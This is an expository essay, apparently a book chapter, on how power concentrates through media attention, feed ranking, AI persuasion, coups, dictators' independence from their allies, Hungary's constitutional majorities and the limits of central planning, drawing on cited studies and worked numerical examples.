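An owner with 10 percent of attention could overturn a defeat by 11 percentage points, one with 20 percent a defeat by 25 points, and one with a third a defeat by 50 points. With half of all attention, the owner could reverse any result. The margin an owner can overturn rises smoothly with attention share, and faster as the share grows. But each election has its own cut-off, which is the share the owner needs to overcome the margin that honest reporting would have produced. In a race that one side would have won by 5 points, the cut-off is about 4.8 percent.

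Prat applied the index to American surveys from 2000 to 2012 and found that television groups ranked above newspapers and websites. The index estimates how far a group could shift opinion under the most favourable assumptions, and measured effects are far smaller. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared American towns whose cable companies had introduced Fox News by 2000 with similar towns that did not yet have it. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Even a shift that small could matter in an election as close as that of 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

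### Changing what people see in their feeds

A social media company can influence opinion without publishing anything itself, by choosing the order in which users see each other's posts. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test this on over 23,000 Facebook users and over 21,000 Instagram users around the 2020 American election. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in order of time instead of Meta's usual ranking. This group spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or reported political behaviour.

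In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of some 23,000 Facebook users, and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues complicated this result in 2024 by showing that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election in ways that reduced misinformation, so even users whose feeds the experiment left alone saw less of it than usual.

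Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign and reordered their feeds for ten days with a browser extension, which didn't require X's cooperation. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes lower in the feed made people feel warmer towards the opposing party, and moving them higher made people feel colder. Each change was about 2 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as Americans' feelings had shifted in three years.

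Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week experiment on X in 2023, randomly assigning nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or a chronological one. Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved some of their opinions in a conservative direction. These users became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The researchers detected no change in which party they supported.

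Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists, and some users started following those activists and kept following them after the ranking was turned off. This persistence is a form of hysteresis in individual users. It may help explain the Facebook results, because Guess and colleagues turned the ranking off for people who had already used it for years. None of these experiments changed the feeds of a whole society, so they can't detect effects that spread from one user to another.

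### Persuasion by AI

A chatbot can also answer each person's objections, which a ranked feed can't do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI, then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

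| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still kept a lead of about 4 points.

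The AI's lead over the coached debaters came largely from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that are consistent with this. In those experiments, factual detail mattered more than model size, and tailoring messages to the individual had mixed results.

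The AI was also better at persuading people to give small sums of money. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 was too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

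The experiments measure how much one conversation can shift opinion, but they don't test what happens when one actor supplies a growing share of all conversations. If every campaign has access to equally persuasive systems, their efforts may partly cancel out, although the companies that build the systems could still decide which positions the systems will argue for.

### Rival sources, distrust and limited attention

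A source usually has competitors, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it can take over public opinion. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010), in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, modelled a society in which several sources, such as parties or media outlets, disagree and never change their positions. Ordinary people in the model never reach a consensus, and their opinions keep fluctuating, with averages that lie between the sources' positions.

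If two sources never change their positions, one at 100 on an opinion scale and the other at 0, and they supply shares a and b of what everyone hears, average opinion settles at 100a/(a + b). Shares of 10 percent and 5 percent bring it to 67. Shares of 1 percent and 0.5 percent also bring it to 67, but much more slowly. The outcome depends on a source's share relative to its unyielding rivals, and it changes smoothly as that share grows. But *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that when such sources reach everybody, their positions alone determine where opinions settle, whatever the public originally believed. If the sources share an owner, they are in effect one source.

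When Russia held its parliamentary election in December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and its signal did not reach everyone. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) estimated that access to NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points. Silencing that one channel could therefore have had a large effect, even though the government's allies already dominated television. A platform that ranks posts from every outlet could weaken a rival without buying it or shutting it down.

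People can also discount a source they distrust if they know what it is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told it was meant to persuade them. Nearly 96 percent of its claims passed an accuracy check, so the warning also reduced the effect of mostly true information. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. In their own experiments, people were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false. Distrust is therefore a weak defence against a source that hides its aims, and people can't rely on spotting its errors.

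Even a very persuasive source has little effect on average opinion if few people pay attention to it. If AI conversations move people by 12.9 points but reach only 2 percent of the public, average opinion moves by about 0.26 points. Human canvassers who moved people by 6.9 points but reached 4 percent would shift it slightly more, by about 0.28 points. Few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot. Limited attention protects people less if they already spend hours a day on a feed or with an assistant that one company controls.

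Inattention can also help a source that already dominates. A government, for example, may not have to block every rival source if most people don't look for one. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to software that bypassed Chinese censorship. Access alone had little effect on what they read, because nearly half never used it and few of the rest looked for foreign news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and their political views changed.

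For opinions that people can hold to varying degrees, one source's influence grows smoothly with its share of what people hear, and faster when rival sources go silent. Shared habits can change abruptly when a committed minority reaches a critical size, often with hysteresis, meaning that the change persists even if the minority then shrinks somewhat below that size. The critical size varies too widely for any single percentage to serve as a warning threshold. Field studies of political opinion have so far measured small shifts, and none has varied one source's share widely enough to detect an abrupt change.

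## Rules and enforcement: when a ruler no longer depends on allies

A government that dominates the news still needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers have to be willing to shoot, and tax collectors have to hand over what they collect. David Hume pointed out in 1741 that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards like men, by their opinion. Every ruler has this problem unless machines replace soldiers and officials. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern, 2016) describes a dictator's monopoly of force as indirect, because he controls the people who control the weapons. His ruling coalition is the group of people whose active support he needs to stay in power.

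A ruler's allies are the people most likely to remove him. According to the political scientist Milan Svolik's figures, about two thirds of the dictators who ruled between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those.

### Why officers back the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh concluded that coups are coordination games, in which, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Most officers care less about which side deserves to win than about avoiding the losing side. Singh compiled data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. He disagrees with Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, which treats them much like battles that the faster and better-organised side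 should win.

Suppose an officer gains 1 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 3 by joining one that fails. If he stays loyal, he loses 1 when the coup succeeds and nothing when it fails. (The numbers are invented.) If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth 4p − 3 on average and loyalty is worth −p, so he joins if p is above 0.6. A rumour that raises his estimate from 0.58 to 0.62 would change his mind. If every officer hears the same rumour and has the same cut-off, the whole army changes sides at once.

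Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook: bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. That evening, the state television news showed Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, standing on a tank and denouncing them. Viewers could see that the plotters did not control everything, and that everyone else watching could see it too. The coup collapsed within three days.

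Singh also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. This fits his theory, since a general can more easily persuade other generals that the outcome is settled. But generals also command more troops, so we would expect the same pattern if coups were decided by fighting. The interviews are better evidence that officers act on their expectations.

If Singh is right, a ruler can lose control of the army in an afternoon without any change in the number of soldiers or tanks. This is a tipping point like those in the naming experiments, but it can happen faster because a single broadcast can change what every officer expects. Players in the experiments learned the new name one partner at a time.

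### Allies who fear one another

Plotters also have to consider what their partners will do after the coup. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) describes a model that Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published in 2008. In the model, any subgroup of a ruling group can eliminate the other members if it has more power than they do, and the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Nobody can credibly promise not to turn on the other survivors later.

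In this model, two people with unequal power can't share, because the stronger eliminates the weaker. Three people with power 3, 4 and 5 can share. Any two could eliminate the third, but the weaker of those two refuses to take part because he would be eliminated next.

If a fourth person with power 10 joins these three, he is the strongest but is eliminated. The other three have a combined power of 12 and would not go on to eliminate one another. Gehlbach and colleagues relate this to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria's colleagues arrested him in June and had him shot in December. If we add a fifth person with power 20 to represent Stalin, no one is eliminated. The other four have 22 and could defeat him, but only with Beria's help, and Beria knows the other three would then eliminate him.

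Stalin is therefore safe with slightly less than half of all the power. He still can't eliminate the others, because together they are stronger than he is. If his power rose from 20 to 23, he could eliminate all of them and would no longer need allies. This model therefore has a true jump at half of the total power.

### Svolik's model of a ruler's rise

Most rulers start out much weaker than this. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), Svolik modelled how a ruler can become independent of the allies who put him in office.

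The ruler begins by promising his allies a share of power as well as money. McGovern explains that Svolik thinks power matters more because losing it leaves the allies less able to punish the ruler next time, as when he takes command of the secret police away from them. If he keeps money he had promised them, they are poorer that year but can still punish him.

The ruler then takes a little more power than he promised, perhaps by replacing a general. His allies see only part of what he does, so they can't be sure whether this is a power grab or an ordinary reshuffle. In the model, as *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014) describes it, they are more likely to attempt a coup the more threatened they feel. But a coup is risky, and if they don't act, the ruler will be stronger the next time they have to decide whether to attempt one.

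A simplified version shows where this leads. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with a probability equal to the allies' share of power. Stopping a ruler who is breaking his promises is worth 10 to them, and a failed rebellion costs them 15. (These numbers are also invented, and Svolik's own model is more elaborate.)

| Ruler's share of power | Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Allies' average gain from rebelling |
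|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | +6.25 |
| 25% | 75% | +3.75 |
| 35% | 65% | +1.25 |
| 45% | 55% | −1.25 |

The allies' gain from rebelling falls steadily as the ruler's share grows, but their decision changes abruptly when that gain reaches zero, at a share of 40 percent. Beyond that point they tolerate further grabs even if they notice every one. A rebellion against a ruler with 45 percent would still succeed more often than not, but the allies would lose too much if it failed.

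If the allies could see everything, a sensible ruler would never take the first step. But if they notice each grab only half the time, and rebel whenever they do, a ruler who starts at 15 percent and takes 10 points at a time has a 0.43 probability of being removed at the first step, 0.38 at the second and 0.33 at the third. About a quarter of such rulers get past the threshold.

Svolik distinguishes contested autocracies, in which the allies can still credibly threaten the ruler, from established autocracies, in which they no longer can. The threshold depends on the country. It would fall from 40 to 25 percent if failed plotters lost 30 instead of 15. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009) argues that commanders of a professional army can make credible threats and promises, which gives a dictator good reason to share power with them.

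Policy in a contested autocracy may already be directed, but by a group. The ruler's own M is limited because allies who strongly object can depose him. Once he passes the threshold, he can direct the same policies alone. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik, 2012) quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who distinguishes only two periods in the structure of supreme authority in the Soviet Union, oligarchy and dictatorship, and places the dictatorship entirely under Stalin. Stalin reached that position gradually. He played the party's factions against each other, removing first Trotsky's left wing and then Bukharin's right wing, and later eliminated many of the old revolutionaries.

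### What the records of dictators show

Most dictators never become independent of their allies. McGovern reports from Svolik's data that the median dictator lasted three and a half years and that only about 10 percent lasted twenty years or longer. A dictator's risk of losing power is highest in the first few years and then falls. Coups also account for a smaller share of exits the longer a dictator has ruled, dropping from 78 percent among those who fall after one to five years to 74 percent after six to ten, 52 percent after eleven to fifteen, and 12 percent after twenty-five to thirty.

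These figures fit the model, but they would also fit a world without a threshold. The coup percentages are shares of exits, so they can fall just because old rulers die. If the risk of a coup stayed at 5 percent a year while the risk of leaving office in other ways rose from 1 to 10 percent, the coup share would fall from 83 to 33 percent.

The average risk of removal could also fall without any ruler becoming safer. Suppose half of all dictators face a 30 percent risk every year and the other half face 5 percent. The average risk in the first year is 17.5 percent. Most of the vulnerable rulers soon lose office, so the average among those still in power is about 9.5 percent in the sixth year and 6 percent in the eleventh.

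Some evidence suggests that rulers differ from the start. In *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, Sudduth and Bell argue that leaders who overthrow a whole regime with a strong and loyal following, as successful rebels do, are protected from most kinds of forced removal. McGovern measured yearly turnover in dictators' cabinets, as a rough sign of purges, for those who took office from 1990 onwards. Turnover averaged about 18 percent and was much the same early and late in their rule. She took this as support for the view that some dictators are mostly loyal to their allies throughout while others betray them early and often. That looks more like two kinds of ruler than one kind crossing a threshold, although a cabinet is an imperfect guide to who keeps a dictator in power.

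McGovern also objects that Svolik used a dictator's time in office as a stand-in for his power over his allies. Using long tenure to explain long tenure is, in her words, "somewhat tautological". A better test would measure the ruler's power separately from his tenure and check whether the risk of a coup drops sharply once that power reaches some level.

The steps of the model are plausible. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, also argues that eliminating rivals may provoke an immediate coup but makes later coups harder. But the sharp threshold comes from treating the allies as a single actor that rebels whenever the average gain is above zero. If some allies are braver than others, or have less to lose, the chance of a rebellion would fall steeply but smoothly as the ruler gains power. The records support the idea that some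 dictators become very secure, but they don't yet show that this happens in a sudden jump.

There is better evidence about what happens when such a ruler dies. The World (2022) describes a study of China in which power sharing resumed after Mao's death and lasted for more than three decades. According to the study, an old guard of senior figures with their own experience and followers can restrain a leader if they trust one another enough to coordinate. A ruler who has broken up these networks could lose some of his power and still be safe, because his allies can no longer organise against him. That would be hysteresis, but in both China and the Soviet Union it ended when the ruler died.

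### Changing how power is won

A leader who controls the rules can also make it harder for opponents to replace him. In Hungary's April 2010 election, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz and a small ally won 52.7 percent of the list vote and 263 of the 386 seats in parliament (68 percent), enough to amend the constitution. The constitution required four fifths of parliament to agree on how to prepare a new one. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to delete that requirement, and adopted a new constitution in 2011 without the support of the other parties.

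It also passed a new electoral law that year, which cut parliament to 199 seats and raised the share of seats elected directly by districts from 46 to 53 percent. Parties already received some credit on the national list for votes cast for their losing district candidates, and the new law also credits them with the votes their winning candidates did not need to win. If a candidate wins a district by 20,000 votes to 15,000, the loser's party adds 15,000 votes to its national total, and the winner's party gets the seat and adds 4,999.

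In 2014 Fidesz won 44.9 percent of the list vote and exactly the 133 seats needed for a two-thirds majority, which let it keep the power to change any rule it liked. The new electoral law doesn't fully explain this result, because the opposition was divided, which would have helped Fidesz under most systems.

Fidesz also protected its changes against later governments. It wrote parts of the tax and pension systems into laws that only a two-thirds majority can change, and gave its appointees long terms, such as nine years for the chief prosecutor and twelve for constitutional judges. A party needed 67 percent of the seats to write these rules, but only 34 percent to block their repeal. This gap is an example of hysteresis. If Fidesz lost an election but kept 34 percent of the seats, its opponents would still have to govern under its rules.

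### What the 2026 election undid

Fidesz fell below the lower level in the election of April 2026. Péter Magyar's centre-right party, Tisza, won two thirds of the seats itself. The electoral law favours whichever party comes first, which this time was Tisza.

Magyar took office in May. AP's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that his government removed many of Orbán's appointees, suspended the news service of public television and radio, and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics. In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning to the post.

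President Tamás Sulyok, elected in 2024 by a parliament that Fidesz controlled, was harder to remove. He could send new laws to the Constitutional Court for review, and he refused to resign. On 13 July, parliament voted 139 to 6 for an amendment to end his term, while Fidesz boycotted the session. But the amendment needed Sulyok's signature. Bluewin's *The new prime minister is making sweeping changes* explains that if he refused, impeaching him would take another two-thirds vote and the approval of the Constitutional Court. The amendment also requires the court's judges to retire at 70, which affects 4 of the 15, including the court's president, Péter Polt, an ally of Orbán.

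So even a two-thirds majority met obstacles that Fidesz had left behind, but it could get around most of them. A smaller victory would probably have changed much less. In Poland, the coalition that defeated the Law and Justice party in 2023 had a majority in parliament but not the three fifths needed to override a presidential veto. The president, an ally of the defeated party, blocked much of the coalition's effort to reform the courts.

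The change in Hungary also left power over the rules as concentrated as before. According to Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president*, Magyar told parliament that under Fidesz "one man's will became the source of legislative work". Now his own party can amend the constitution alone. The July amendment limits members of parliament to twelve years, so Fidesz group leader Gergely Gulyás can't run in the next election. Fidesz supporters called this tyranny. The eight-year limit on prime ministers also applies to Magyar, and he has promised to draft a new constitution with public participation from the autumn. Unless that constitution makes future amendments harder, perhaps by requiring a referendum, the next party to win a two-thirds majority will have the same power.

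### Do the rules bind anyone?

Focusing on majorities may confuse formal rules with actual power. Gehlbach and colleagues warn that researchers can't take a dictatorship's formal institutions at face value and must explain why anyone complies with them. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that dictators accept parties and councils that restrain them while their allies are strong enough to insist, but may abandon these institutions when the balance of power shifts markedly.

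In China, leaders have held power without the highest offices, and rules have changed to fit the power a leader already had. Deng Xiaoping was the country's most powerful politician in the 1980s, though he was never head of state, head of government or general secretary of the party. In 2018 the National People's Congress abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi Jinping had already removed many rivals through an anti-corruption campaign, and his posts as head of the party and the military had no formal term limit, so the vote probably displayed his power more than it increased it.

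A formal majority can also make a leader look more independent than he is. Hungary's July amendment needed 133 votes and received 139, so it would have failed if seven of its supporters had refused. Magyar still depends on allies, much as a dictator does, although his allies risk their careers rather than their lives. Orbán's control over the constitution also depended on a few seats. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in early 2015 and regained it only in 2018. In November 2016, his constitutional amendment on the resettlement of migrants failed by two votes. While Fidesz held two thirds of the seats, Orbán's M was close to 1 for constitutional amendments, but it was evidently much lower for the result of the April 2026 election.

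The sceptic is right that a rule has no force if nobody acts on it, but Singh's account of coups suggests why rules often matter anyway. Officers deciding whom to obey want to know whom everyone else will obey, and they can all get the same answer from a certified election result. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that constitutions help citizens in a similar way, by showing them all when a government has gone too far. On this view, the two-thirds line in Hungary was a real threshold because courts, officials and police all expected one another to respect it. In a country without that shared expectation, the same number of seats might change very little.

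Where people follow the rules, a group's control over those rules jumps when it reaches the majority legally required to change them. Losing that majority often doesn't reverse the change, because undoing the new rules takes as large a majority as making them did. A ruler's independence from his allies grows steeply as he gains power, but we can't tell from the records of dictators' careers whether it jumps at a threshold or changes smoothly. An army can switch sides abruptly even when nobody's share of power has changed.

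## Why control over people and resources may not give control over results

A leader with a loyal army and enough votes to change any law still has to know what to order. The minister who fixed the price of tomatoes at two dollars a kilo could rely on her inspectors to enforce it, but she presumably also wanted people to be able to buy tomatoes. If a late frost pushes farmers' costs up to $2.50, some will sell in the next town or plant onions instead, and shops will run out of tomatoes at the official price. Her M is far lower for the supply than for the price.

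### Knowledge that a planner can't collect

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that an economy depends on countless facts, each known to a few people. Farmers, for example, know about a frost before a government minister does. Hayek granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But people also act on what they know about one place at one moment, like the shipper who earns his living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

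Statistics don't solve the problem, because officials who compile them have to lump together things that differ in quality and location. A figure of 5,000 tonnes of tomatoes may include ripe ones beside a main road and green ones behind a flooded bridge. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs Hayek's argument, adds that much of this knowledge is tacit, so people can use it but can't put it into words.

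Hayek thought prices convey information that a planner can't collect. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Hardly any of the thousands of people who use tin know which of these happened, and they don't need to. They see that tin costs more, so they use less of it or switch to a substitute, whose price then rises too.

Planners also have to act quickly. In Hayek's view, economic problems arise only because things change. A planner could slowly get the details right in an economy that never changed, but would have to respond to news of a frost within a day. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn about conditions elsewhere from prices.

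### How long the calculation would take

A planner who somehow had all the facts would still need to work out the best plan. Hayek regarded this as a problem of pure logic, separate from the one societies actually face. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), assumed the facts were available and asked how long a computer would need to find the best plan.

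The planner's task is a linear program, which means choosing quantities to make a weighted total as large as possible without exceeding the available resources. With n quantities to choose, m constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best methods Shalizi knew of were guaranteed to finish in a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) n² log(1/ε).

If constraints grow in step with quantities, the time grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because the time depends only on the logarithm of the allowed error, ε. Allowing an error of 10 percent instead of 1 percent halves the time.

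The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a planning problem with that many quantities in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners also have to decide where each product goes. With a thousand locations, the problem has 12 billion quantities and would take about a thousand years to solve, even at that speed.

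That figure depends on the methods of 2012. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose guaranteed time grows roughly as n^2.37. Scaling up Shalizi's one-second calculation as before would then take it to five months instead of a thousand years, although their result is theoretical and not software that a ministry could run. Computing may therefore be the weaker obstacle.

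Faster computers wouldn't make a planner's data accurate, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy for factory managers who lie about what they can produce. The planner also has to decide the relative value of every product in every place, such as how many nappies a bedsheet is worth. A dictator can insist on his own values, but no one has real preferences about 12 billion things. His officials will have to set most of the values, and their choices will shape the plan.

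Shalizi also criticizes markets. A hungry person without money doesn't raise the price of bread, so prices don't reflect her need.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby identified a limit that applies even to a controller who sees everything. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he imagined a game in which a disturbance occurs, the controller sees it and picks a response, and a table determines the outcome. He assumed that if the controller always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. The controller therefore needs a different response for each disturbance to get the same result every time.

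Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of disturbance and she has 100 responses. Each response produces the result she wants against at most one disturbance, so she can get that result against at most 100 of them. The same holds for her second choice of result, and for every other. To cover all 1,000 disturbances, she has to put up with at least

1,000/100 = 10

kinds of outcome. In bits, the minimum variety of outcomes is log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 100, or about 3.3, which is log₂ 10. If all the disturbances are equally likely, she gets her preferred result at most 10 percent of the time. With 500 responses the ceiling is 50 percent, and with 1,000 it is 100 percent.

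Ashby pointed out that no invention can overturn the law of requisite variety, because it concerns how entries can be arranged in a table, not any machine. But one response can sometimes handle several disturbances, as a roof keeps out rain, snow and hail. If every response gave the same result against five disturbances, 100 responses could limit the outcomes to two kinds. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium, for example, finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment just by varying how often it moves at random.

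The law shows why a ruler who wants detailed results has to delegate, though it doesn't show that a large society is ungovernable. A thousand officials can respond to far more situations than one ruler can, but the officials then choose the responses. Bar-Yam (2018) similarly argues in *Power and Leadership* that putting one person in charge lets a group do things its members couldn't do separately, such as hunting large animals, but that distributed control works better under highly complex conditions.

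### What officials and citizens conceal

Delegation works only if officials want roughly what the ruler wants. Chin and colleagues list this as a condition for being in control, along with a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Fear can damage the ruler's sensing. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma, in which the more power a dictator has to punish people, the more reason they have to profess support and the less he can learn from hearing it.

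Officials who fear a superior also report the figures the superior hopes to see. If each of five levels of officials adds 10 percent to the harvest, the ruler receives a figure 61 percent too high. He could correct for this if the exaggeration were always the same, but it varies with the officials' ambition and fear. In China in 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, local officials competed to report record crops. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was around 200 million. It then took more grain from the villages based on the false reports, which worsened the famine that followed.

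A ruler can have several agencies check one another. This helps, but inspectors have careers to protect too.

Citizens may hide their opinions even from an honest inspector. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and in a 1991 article he used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Suppose ten people will each protest openly once a certain percentage of the group is already protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100, so only the first person protests. If a private grievance then lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, she joins and brings the total to 20 percent. That is enough for the third person to join, and the protest spreads until nine of the ten are protesting.

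A ruler who counted protesters would have seen just one, whether the second person's threshold was 20 or 11. The other nine might not have known how close they were either. Kuran cites a survey, taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, that asked East Germans whether they had expected the revolution a year earlier. About three quarters said it had surprised them completely.

### Moving people without raising harvests

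James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes a government that controlled people's movements but did not get the result it wanted. President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania wanted scattered farmers to live in villages, where they could share schools, clean water and modern farming methods. When few moved voluntarily, he made moving compulsory. Between 1973 and 1976 officials, sometimes with the army's help, moved at least five million people.

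Officials often put the new villages beside main roads, which made them easy to reach and supervise. Many farmers ended up far from their fields or on poor soil, where their knowledge of their old land was of little use. The government had expected larger harvests, but food production fell and the country had to import large amounts of grain. Drought was partly to blame, so we can't tell from Scott's case how much of the shortage the resettlement caused.

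Michael Mann's 1984 distinction between despotic and infrastructural power helps explain such cases. Despotic power is a ruler's freedom to decide without negotiating with others. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor had great despotic power and could have anyone at court executed, but his ability to enforce orders weakened with distance from the capital. A modern democratic government has less despotic power, yet it can deduct income tax from nearly everyone's wages.

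The two kinds of power don't necessarily grow together. Britain in the late eighteenth century collected far more tax per person than China did, although its king needed Parliament's consent. Debin Ma and Jared Rubin argue that the Chinese emperor's unchecked power was part of the reason, because he couldn't credibly promise to let his tax collectors keep what they earned.

Mann thought the Soviet Union had both despotic and infrastructural power. Its government could decide freely and had officials in every district to pass on its orders, but a government can have infrastructural power without knowing which orders to give. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* describes factories that worked to meet quarterly targets and faced few consequences for making poor goods or goods nobody had asked for. Overpriced products piled up in warehouses while people queued for underpriced ones.

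### Narrow aims and the ease of destruction

The Soviet government put the first satellite into orbit in 1957 and the first person in 1961. Nove's *Problems and Prospects of the Soviet Economy* traced the system's strengths and weaknesses to how much priority an activity had and how easy it was to plan. The space programme had high priority, so when it ran short of good engineers or metal, the government could take them from other industries. Its success was also easy to judge, since everyone could tell whether the satellite was in orbit. Shoe production is harder to plan because shoes have to fit millions of different feet, and a government can't give every industry priority over the rest.

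Stopping something usually takes less knowledge than building it. Suppose a design has 100 parts that all have to work, and the planner has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the whole design works only about 37 percent of the time. A saboteur needs to find only one vital part. In Ashby's terms, a builder will accept very few outcomes, while someone who wants to prevent a result will accept any outcome except that one.

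In 1958, China's government began a campaign to kill sparrows because they ate grain. People across the country banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion, and nearly wiped them out. But sparrows also eat insects, which then multiplied. Eyal Frank and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the loss of the birds accounted for about a fifth of the fall in crop production during the famine. The government could have the sparrows killed without knowing much about them, but raising the harvest would have required somebody to know what they ate.

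American sanctions on Iran likewise deterred trade without producing the agreement the US government wanted. Bans can also fail. After the United States outlawed the sale of alcohol in 1920, drinkers bought it from smugglers. A ban works best when the banned goods must pass through a few places that the government can watch.

A ruler can silence a newspaper or close a border without knowing how to make the economy grow, which helps him if his main aim is to stay in power.

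### Whether AI removes the limit

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot, because machines can increasingly record what local people know and can process far more of it than any manager. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) likewise observes that a trained model can hold something like tacit knowledge in a form that other machines can use but people can't read.

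In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a headquarters and its local managers decide who should own assets such as the ovens in a chain of cafes. A manager who owns her oven has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if her deal with headquarters broke down. As long as only she has that knowledge, headquarters can't use the oven without her, and local ownership creates more value.

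Once AI can record the knowledge and pass it on, headquarters may do better by coordinating all the cafes. Let coordination multiply the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and let α be the fraction of that value she could obtain without headquarters. If headquarters can process information about K of its N cafes, central ownership is certain to create more value when

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

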